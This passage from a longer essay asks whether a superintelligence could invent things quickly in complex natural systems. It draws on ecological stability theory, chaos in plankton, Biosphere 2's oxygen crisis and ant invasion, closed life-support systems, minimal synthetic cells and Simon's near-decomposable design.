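His general argument relies on his own principle that almost all complicated processes perform equally sophisticated computations. If that is true, neither a person nor an AI can systematically outguess them. The principle is a conjecture about nature, and one network's failure is weak evidence for it, since a larger network might have done better.

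If the conjecture is true, it would refute the most extreme version of the claim about instant discovery, because predicting an irreducible process with a trillion steps would take about a trillion steps. But it does not limit how long each step takes. Weather centres calculate ten days of weather within hours. A simulation of an irreducible process can therefore run far ahead of the real one if the rules and the starting state are known.

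Wolfram says that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, or aspects that someone can predict with limited effort. For example, engineers can calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature, volume and amount without following its molecules. Science and technology have mostly developed around such regularities, and Wolfram expects AI to help find more of them. His argument does not rule out the regularities that a particular invention would need.

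### May's condition and real food webs

Ecologists have their own mathematical result about complexity. In 1972, Robert May asked when a large ecosystem would recover from a small disturbance. His model had S species, and any two interacted with probability C. The effects of these interactions were random, as likely to help as to harm, with a typical strength of σ. Without them, each species would return to its usual numbers at a rate of 1.

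If x lists how far each population is from its usual size, then

dx/dt = (B − I)x

where B is the table of random effects and I represents each species' own return to normal. The eigenvalues of B − I are the rates at which different patterns of disturbance grow or shrink, and the system recovers only if all of them have negative real parts. For a large random table, the eigenvalues of B fill a disc of radius σ√(SC) centred on zero. Subtracting I moves the disc one unit to the left. All of it then lies below zero if

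σ√(SC) < 1

The more species a random ecosystem has, the weaker their effects on one another must be, or even the smallest disturbance will grow. If a tenth of the pairs are linked, σ, which measures the strength of these effects, must be below about 0.32 with 100 species and below 0.1 with 1,000.

The limit depends heavily on how species interact. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (2011), by Stefano Allesina and Si Tang, sets σ at 0.5 and again assumes that a tenth of species pairs interact. The limit is then 40 species if the interactions are random, but 304 if they are all between predators and prey. If every interaction benefits both species, the limit is about 26 by the formula in *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), because the gains reinforce one another.

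Real food webs do not follow May's rule for random ones. *No complexity-stability relationship in natural communities* (Jacquet, Moritz and colleagues, 2013) analysed 119 food webs from seas, lakes and land. The number of species had no clear effect on stability, and May's combined measure of complexity, σ√(SC), explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in stability. One reason is that interactions were generally weaker in the webs with more species and links. When Jacquet and colleagues shuffled the webs to remove their natural structure, the more complex webs were less stable, as May had predicted.

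It is less certain which features stabilise food webs. Jacquet and colleagues found that having many weak links made food webs more stable, whereas Allesina and Tang found that it made predator–prey networks less stable. The 119 webs were also partly models, based on estimates of diets and population sizes and the assumption that the populations were in balance. But *Trophic coherence determines food-web stability* (2014) also found almost no link between stability and the number of species, which makes the main finding more credible.

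May's condition is poor support for the view that natural systems are too complex to model. It uses only three numbers, and no details about particular species, to determine whether a huge random ecosystem will recover. The structure of real ecosystems is not random, so researchers also have to find out which species eat which and how much. This takes long fieldwork, but it is an ordinary scientific problem.

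The condition is also less restrictive for designers, because they do not have to choose species at random. In an example with 12 species and 15 per cent of the possible links, May found that almost no random arrangement was stable. When he divided the same species into three separate groups of four, with the same number of links overall, 35 per cent of the arrangements were stable.

### Forecasting plankton and salmon

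A stable ecosystem can still be hard to forecast, because stability in May's sense covers only recovery from small disturbances. The clearest experimental evidence of chaos in a food web comes from a 2008 study by Elisa Benincà and colleagues of a Baltic Sea plankton community that had lived in a laboratory tank for more than six years. Light and temperature stayed constant, yet the population of each kind of organism kept rising and falling, some by factors of thousands. Measurements of how fast similar states drifted apart showed chaos, and forecasts were useful for only 15 to 30 days.

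A better model of the outside world would not have extended that horizon, because outside conditions were constant. The fluctuations came from the organisms' effects on one another. In the open sea, weather and currents would add uncertainty.

Not all populations behave like this. In 2022, Tanya Rogers and colleagues tested 172 records of wild populations and found chaos in more than 30 per cent. It was most common in plankton and insects and least common in birds and mammals. Many of the records were short and noisy, so the true share could differ, but the study gives no reason to think every ecosystem is chaotic.

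Scientists can sometimes make useful forecasts without knowing a system's underlying equations. In 2015, Hao Ye and colleagues predicted how many sockeye salmon would return to Canada's Fraser River by looking for similar patterns in past data. Their forecasts were more accurate than those of a standard fisheries model, especially when they included sea temperatures. Fishery managers can use such estimates to set catch limits even if nobody can predict what will happen to each fish.

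### Control without exact prediction

Engineers seldom need to predict a system exactly if they can keep measuring and correcting it. Suppose deviations from a target double every two days, but engineers measure the system daily and push it back to within one unit of the target. The deviation grows by a factor of √2 between corrections, so it never exceeds about 1.4 units. Engineers can keep this up for a year with measurements of ordinary accuracy. To predict the same system a year ahead from one initial set of measurements, they would need those measurements to be roughly 10^55 times more accurate.

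Control of this kind requires pushes that are strong and fast enough. A doctor can adjust a patient's insulin several times a day, but nobody can steer a hurricane. The person in control also has to know which way each push will move the system. This requires much less knowledge than a full model, but people usually have to run experiments to get it.

Some useful interventions in natural systems work without constant correction. In 1973, researchers in Canada divided a lake with a plastic curtain and added carbon and nitrogen to both halves, but phosphorus to only one. The half with phosphorus soon turned green with algae. The researchers did not need to predict the daily numbers of each species, which they could not have done. The result helped persuade governments to limit phosphorus in detergents and sewage, which has cleared algae from many lakes.

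Drugs can work in a similar way. An antibiotic can cure an infection in patients whose bodies differ in many ways that nobody has modelled, because it attacks something that bacteria have and human cells lack. A superintelligence could look for more inventions that depend on a few reliable effects. It could also choose designs that shield the working parts from their surroundings, as engineers do when they seal a computer chip in a case.

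Inventions that have to work outside controlled conditions take longer to test. If someone releases a microbe designed to break down plastic in rivers, its effect on other species may depend on floods, temperatures and evolution over several years. Managers could start with one isolated stretch of river, watch what happened and adjust the design without an exact model of the whole system, but they would have to wait for the seasons to pass.

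## Attempts to build ecosystems and cells, and what they show about invention

Managing a lake is easier than making one, and many critics doubt that engineers could assemble a living system whose parts sustain one another. The largest attempt was Biosphere 2, a sealed glasshouse in the Arizona desert where eight people spent two years trying to live on what the plants, animals and microbes around them provided.

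### Three acres under glass

The idea for Biosphere 2 came from the residents of a ranch in New Mexico, who divided their time between experimental theatre, farming and furniture-making. They chose the name because the Earth was the first biosphere. Ed Bass, from a wealthy Texas family, backed the project, which cost about $200 million (Zimmer, 2019).

The building covered 1.28 hectares and held a rainforest, a savannah, a desert, a marsh, a small ocean with a coral reef, a farm and living quarters. *Using a Closed Ecological System to Study Earth's Biosphere* (Nelson, Burgess and colleagues, 1993) explains that the builders closed the building to matter but not to energy. Sunlight came through the glass, and an energy plant outside supplied electricity and chilled water. If the cooling had failed on a summer day, the air inside could have risen above 60°C within hours.

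The builders put in about 3,000 species, more than they expected to survive, because nobody could predict which ones would form lasting food webs. They tried to plan some of the links. For example, bushbabies, which are small African primates, need fruit and acacia gum, so the plant list had to supply both. For the marsh, the builders instead brought in boxes of soil from the Florida Everglades with the plants still growing in them.

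The first crew entered Biosphere 2 on 26 September 1991 and came out exactly two years later. *Biospherics and Biosphere 2, mission one (1991–1993)* (Allen, who led the project, and Nelson, a crew member, 1999) reports that a farm of a fifth of a hectare supplied 81 per cent of the crew's diet. The crew also ate food that the farm had produced before the doors closed. Unusually cloudy weather held back the crops, and the University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Biosphere 2* reports that the crew lost an average of 16 per cent of their body weight in the first six months.

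### Where the oxygen went

Dempster (2008), the project's chief engineer, reports in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* that oxygen fell from 20.9 per cent of the air at the start to about 14.4 per cent by mid-January 1993, after 475 days. The crew were getting about as much oxygen as climbers do above 4,000 metres, and they struggled with stairs. The managers then pumped in more oxygen from tanker trucks.

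Soil microbes had used up the oxygen. The builders had mixed large amounts of peat and compost into the soil to feed the crops, and microbes consume oxygen and give off carbon dioxide as they break such material down. Nelson, Dempster and colleagues (1994), in *Atmospheric Dynamics and Bioregenerative Technologies in a Soil-Based Ecological Life Support System*, estimate that the soil held about 540 tonnes of organic carbon, over 5,000 times as much carbon as the air. On Earth as a whole, soil holds about twice as much carbon as the air.

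This was dangerous because microbes could have used up all the oxygen in the air by breaking down less than 3 per cent of the carbon in the soil. The air held about 1.2 million moles of oxygen, and microbes use roughly one mole of oxygen for each mole of carbon they break down, so about 14 tonnes of carbon would have been enough. Only the plants' photosynthesis could replace the lost oxygen.

But the carbon dioxide was missing. It should have risen by about as much as the oxygen fell, to several per cent of the air, and yet its daily peak never went much above 0.4 per cent. A chemical scrubber accounted for only a small part of the difference. Jeff Severinghaus, then a graduate student, and colleagues traced most of the rest to the building's bare concrete, which contains calcium hydroxide:

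Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O

Concrete samples from inside the building had a carbonate layer about 2 centimetres thick, ten times as thick as the layer in samples from outside. The concrete had absorbed carbon dioxide that plants could otherwise have turned back into oxygen. This unplanned absorption also protected the crew, because by a rough estimate carbon dioxide would have risen above 2 per cent of the air in a single winter without it.

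Nobody would have noticed Biosphere 2's loss of oxygen in a leakier building. Oxygen fell by an average of 140 parts per million a day. If leaks had replaced 1 per cent of the air each day, the shortfall would have levelled off at 140/0.01, or 14,000 parts per million, leaving oxygen at about 19.5 per cent. Earlier sealed habitats leaked between 1 and 10 per cent a day. Biosphere 2 leaked less than 10 per cent a year, so it was the first in which anyone could have noticed the loss.

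Small ecosystems also change quickly. A molecule of carbon dioxide stays in the Earth's atmosphere for about three years, but in Biosphere 2 it stayed for one to four days. Carbon dioxide levels could swing by 600 or 700 parts per million between day and night. The crew tried to limit the winter rise by pruning fast-growing plants, drying the cuttings so that they would not rot, and stopping composting.

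Nitrous oxide rose too, by about 40 parts per million a year. On Earth, ultraviolet light breaks it down in the stratosphere. The builders had copied seven kinds of landscape but not this process, and the glass roof blocked over 99 per cent of ultraviolet light.

### Extinctions and ants

Nineteen of the 25 vertebrate species died out, according to EBSCO's *Biosphere 2*. The hummingbirds and honeybees died, which left crops without pollinators, while cockroaches multiplied.

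So did the crazy ant, a species that nobody had chosen. It did not appear in surveys of the building in 1990 and 1991, but it was extremely common by 1993, and by 1996 it made up more than 99.9 per cent of the ants that came to bait. *Ecological dominance by Paratrechina longicornis* reports that it lived almost entirely on the sugary liquid that scale insects and mealybugs produce. Apart from the ants and those insects, the only invertebrates still thriving in 1997 had armour, like millipedes, or were tiny and lived underground. *Biosphere 2 Reexamined* reports that a survey in 2018 found the ant in every habitat it examined, and Michigan Public (2025) described a visit when the ant was still in the rainforest.

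In this respect, Biosphere 2 came to resemble natural ecosystems in disturbed tropical habitats that such ants invade, though its builders had wanted a different kind of ecosystem.

The plants did better than the animals. Plant mass grew by about half during the two years, and most of the coral reef survived. But the crew helped by weeding, cutting grass and removing fish that ate too much. In *Some Ecological and Human Lessons of Biosphere 2*, Nelson (2018) compares the crew's work to that of top predators in a wild ecosystem.

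The eight crew members walked out healthy, but they had needed tankers of oxygen, outside power and, as Zimmer reports, deliveries of seeds, vitamins and mousetraps about twice a month. Allen and Nelson were therefore too generous in concluding that the crew's health proved that artificial biospheres can work. The ecologists Joel Cohen and David Tilman were fairer. They wrote that no one yet knew how to engineer the life support that natural ecosystems provide, which leaves open whether someone could learn.

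### Smaller and simpler systems

Sealed ecosystems can last much longer if they don't have to support people. Clair Folsome of the University of Hawaii sealed seawater, sand, algae, microbes and air in flasks of one to five litres. Some of the ecosystems sealed in 1968 were still working 25 years later.

Adding people makes the task much harder. In 1961, Yevgeny Shepelev spent a day in a sealed chamber in Moscow with about 30 litres of green algae, which supplied all his air and water. The algae were unpleasant to eat, so later designers turned to crops. BIOS-3, in Siberia, housed two or three people for up to six months in 315 cubic metres. Wheat and vegetables grown under lamps supplied about half of the crew's food, and the facility recycled over 90 per cent of its air and water. The crew still brought in dried meat, sent most of their waste outside and burned off trace gases.

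Lunar Palace 1, at Beihang University in Beijing, ran for 370 days in 2017 and 2018 with two crews of four taking turns. Its team reported recycling about 98 per cent of the materials.

| System | People at a time | Longest run | What came from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folsome's flasks | none | at least 25 years | light |
| BIOS-3 | 2–3 | 6 months | electricity, about half the food |
| Lunar Palace 1 | 4 | 370 days | electricity, some food |
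| Biosphere 2 | 8 | 2 years | sunlight, electricity, oxygen, small supplies |

The European Space Agency's MELiSSA project, which dates from the late 1980s, separates the parts further. It divides the recycling that happens in a lake among connected tanks. Bacteria in some tanks break down waste and turn ammonia into nitrate, and algae and plants in others use the products to make food and oxygen. Engineers can measure and adjust each tank separately. The project's pilot plant in Barcelona has used rats in place of a crew, and after more than three decades the complete loop has not yet supported people.

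Biosphere 2 grew more of its crew's food than BIOS-3 did and also recycled their waste. But BIOS-3 had steadier air, largely because its operators controlled the light and had far less soil and fewer species to manage. So far, designs with fewer species under closer control have been safer for keeping people alive.

### A limit in principle or a lack of practice

In Do the Math's *Biosphere Theatrics*, the physicist Tom Murphy argues that Biosphere 2 could never have worked. He thinks no brain can foresee all the interactions among thousands of species that have never lived together, and that only species that have evolved together for a long time can form a lasting ecosystem. He estimates that this would take at least a few thousand years, so Biosphere 2, which ran into trouble within two, was nowhere near success. He adds that it was using up its initial stocks from the first day.

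Murphy is right about the stocks, as the oxygen figures show, but the claim about evolution is too strong. Ascension Island, in the South Atlantic, had a nearly bare mountain until the Royal Navy began planting it around 1850 with species from several continents. Those plants now form a cloud forest. The forest isn't sealed, since it draws on the whole Earth's atmosphere, and it has crowded out some native ferns. But it shows that species with no shared history can form a working ecosystem in much less than a thousand years.

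The faults that investigators traced in Biosphere 2 also look more like mistakes than laws of nature. Halving the organic matter in the soil might have cut the loss of oxygen to about a tenth of the stock each year, which the crew could have tolerated. Sealing the concrete was easy once someone knew that it mattered. The University of Edinburgh blames poor planning and ecological naivety, and for the soil this seems fair. (The same page is wrong about the air, though. It describes the crew opening the building to the outside every day, whereas Dempster's tests with tracer gases rule out so much exchange.)

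One round of corrections helped. A second crew of seven entered in March 1994 and grew all of their own food for six months, until new managers ended the mission.

A superintelligence would probably have avoided the oxygen crisis, since a carbon budget and a list of materials that absorb carbon dioxide would have shown the danger. It might also have kept out the ant, a known invader of disturbed habitats. The builders chose not to sterilise the site because they thought sterilising it would make pest outbreaks more likely. It is much less clear that any planner could have predicted which of 3,000 species would survive.

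Here the length of each trial matters more than the designer's cleverness. If a slow fault takes two years to appear and a lasting design needs five rounds of correction, the work takes ten years. Building many habitats at once would reveal more faults per round and distinguish bad luck from bad design, which is impossible with a single building, but each round would still take two years. Such a programme could be "instantaneous" in the modest sense but not in the practical one.

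The usual reply to this objection is that evolution built forests, reefs and brains without foresight, so it must be possible to make them. Chalmers argued in the same way about human intelligence. This is a good argument that such things can be made, but it gives little reason to think they can be made quickly. Life existed for more than a billion years before oxygen built up in the air, and evolution took place across a whole planet. Any arrangement that lasted was also good enough, whereas an engineer usually wants a particular one. On the other hand, engineers can start with existing organisms or move whole pieces of a habitat, as the builders did with the marsh.

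### Cells that nobody fully understands

Biologists face the same problem on a smaller scale, with much quicker trials. In 2010, a team at the J. Craig Venter Institute in the United States made a copy of a bacterium's genome from chemicals and put it into a cell of a related species, which then grew and divided under the copy's control. The team next tried to find the smallest set of genes that would support life. In 2016, it announced JCVI-syn3.0, a cell with 473 genes, down from 901, and nobody knew what 149 of the 473 did.

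The team first tried to design this cell mainly from what biologists already knew, but that was not enough to produce a living cell. The researchers then disrupted genes at random to see which ones a cell needed to live or to grow well. With better data of this kind, they succeeded after three rounds of design, construction and testing.

Even then, the cells often took on odd shapes when they divided. James Pelletier and colleagues found in 2021 that restoring seven genes corrected this, though only two of the seven had a known role in cell division. Another group let a version of the minimal cell evolve, and it regained the fitness it had lost when the designers removed genes. The designers could not restore that fitness themselves, but evolution took 300 days, or about 2,000 generations, to do it.

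These results suggest that engineers can build a living system before they understand it. They suggest just as strongly that thought alone is not enough, because the team used experiments to learn which genes to keep.

Simulations of whole cells have improved more slowly than AI has. In 2012, Markus Covert's group at Stanford published the first model to include every known gene function of a bacterium. The bacterium had 525 genes, and simulating one division took about ten hours, roughly as long as a real division takes. In 2026, Zaida Luthey-Schulten's group at the University of Illinois published a three-dimensional simulation of the entire life cycle of a close relative of JCVI-syn3.0. It reproduced the cell's measured doubling time and several other properties that the researchers had checked in the laboratory.

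The real cell takes about 105 minutes to complete that cycle, while the simulation took days on graphics processors. For now, growing this bacterium is a faster way to find out what it will do than simulating it. Better computers should reverse that, but they will not supply the gene functions that nobody has identified. A human cell is much harder to simulate because it has about 20,000 protein-coding genes and constantly receives signals from neighbouring cells.

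AI can sometimes design a genome without such a model. In 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used AI trained on DNA sequences to write about 300 complete genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. Sixteen worked. A success rate of one in twenty is excellent when a test takes hours and costs little. Testing 300 habitats like Biosphere 2 would cost $60 billion at the original price, and the results would take two years.

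### Copying nature and replacing its functions

Even if engineers never learn to copy a rainforest, they might still invent quickly, because most inventions replace only one function of a natural system.

Aircraft are the familiar example. A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust. In 1799, the English engineer George Cayley sketched a machine that separated the two, with a fixed wing to hold it up and a separate mechanism to push it forward. The Wright brothers learned from watching birds twist their wings to steer, but their aeroplane of 1903 had propellers and did not flap. An airliner still cannot land on a branch, heal a broken wing or reproduce, but it doesn't need to do any of these to carry passengers.

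Fertiliser is a closer comparison, because the natural and industrial processes both make ammonia. Nitrogenase, the bacterial enzyme that chemists hope to simulate with quantum computers, makes it from nitrogen in the air at ordinary temperatures and pressures. The Haber–Bosch process uses an iron catalyst at 400 to 500°C and more than a hundred times normal air pressure. Fritz Haber demonstrated the method in 1909, and the first factory opened in 1913. Chemists did not publish the enzyme's structure until 1992. About half the world's people now eat food that depends on the industrial process.

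So industry fixed nitrogen some 80 years before anyone saw the structure of the natural enzyme it would otherwise have had to copy. Inventors can replace a natural function without understanding the original, but they still have to test the substitute. The work took four years, during which Alwin Mittasch's team tested thousands of catalysts.

Life support has developed in the same way. People have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000 without a forest or a marsh. Machines there recover about 98 per cent of the water and split some of it to make oxygen. The station has kept people alive for far longer than Biosphere 2 did, but it depends on cargo ships bringing food from farms on Earth.

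### Why engineers choose separable parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon explained why designs like these are easier to develop. He called a system "nearly decomposable" if the interactions within each part are much stronger than those between parts. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently over short periods. Over longer periods, the other parts affect it only through a few overall quantities, such as the total power they draw.

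Simon illustrated this with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 pieces each. One adds the pieces one at a time, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever a customer interrupts. The other makes stable groups of ten pieces, then joins ten groups into a larger one, and so on. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption at each piece. The average number of steps needed to finish n pieces in a row is

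(0.99^(−n) − 1)/0.01

For 1,000 pieces, this comes to about 2.3 million steps. For a group of ten it is about 10.6, and the second watchmaker needs 111 such groups, or fewer than 1,200 steps in all. The first watchmaker therefore works about 2,000 times as long on each watch. (Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000.)

Separable parts also shorten the search for a good design. If a machine has ten parts with ten options for each, and the parts hardly affect one another, an engineer can choose the best options with 100 tests and run most of them at the same time. If every choice changes the effect of every other, there are ten billion combinations to consider. Better predictions would reduce both numbers, but the search with separable parts starts out far smaller.

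By contrast, all of Biosphere 2's landscapes shared the same air. During the first winter, the crew kept watering the desert so that its plants would go on absorbing carbon dioxide from that air, but the water helped dense shrubs spread and crowd out the succulents, which turned part of the desert into scrub. Columbia University took over the building in 1996 and divided it into sections with separate air. This made the building more useful to science because researchers could compare plants at different levels of carbon dioxide.

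Simon thought that most natural systems are nearly decomposable too, because evolution, like the second watchmaker, succeeds faster with stable parts. Bodies have organs and cells, and a surgeon can replace a hip without changing the rest of the body's design. May's model ecosystems were more stable when he divided their species into groups. The interdependence of living things is therefore a matter of degree.

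### Where the objection keeps its force

A substitute is not enough when people want the natural system itself. A concrete breakwater can protect a coast as a coral reef does, but it doesn't bring the reef back. Many of the large corals that build reefs grow only about a centimetre a year. Divers can speed this up by planting small fragments that fuse together. A superintelligence might breed hardier corals, but it would still have to wait through several hot summers to learn whether they survived.

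The human body is an intermediate case. A dialysis machine filters blood in place of the kidneys, but it does not make erythropoietin, the kidney hormone that stimulates red blood cell production, so doctors often have to give patients that separately. People who build substitutes tend to discover the original's other functions one at a time. The interdependence of the body's parts is also one reason drugs need clinical trials.

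Climate is the hardest case. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, its particles reflected enough sunlight to cool the world by about half a degree for a year or so. Aircraft releasing particles could probably produce a similar effect, but this would not lower carbon dioxide or make the oceans less acidic. There is also no second Earth to serve as a control, so researchers would need years of measurements to separate changes in regional rainfall from ordinary variation, while the whole world lived with the effects.

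Another version of the objection is that technology itself depends on a healthy biosphere. *Energy, Complexity, and the Singularity* (Peacock, 2017) argues that Kurzweil and others greatly underestimate this dependence. Peacock sees climate change and the loss of species as immediate threats, and says people should not count on hypothetical advances in AI to remove them.

Even computing depends on the biosphere. During Taiwan's 2021 drought, the chip maker TSMC kept producing by hiring trucks to bring water to its factories. Rich industries can often buy substitutes like this for a while. A damaged biosphere would threaten invention mainly by disrupting the food, water and political order that chip factories and their workers depend on. As long as those hold, this dependence doesn't limit how fast invention can go.

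Biosphere 2 gives a reason to be careful with speed. Its oxygen fell too slowly for anyone to feel the change from one day to the next, and investigators needed months to find the cause, even in a sealed building full of sensors. If a superintelligence introduced thousands of new substances in a year, some could do similarly gradual harm, and people would already be using them widely by the time measurements showed it.
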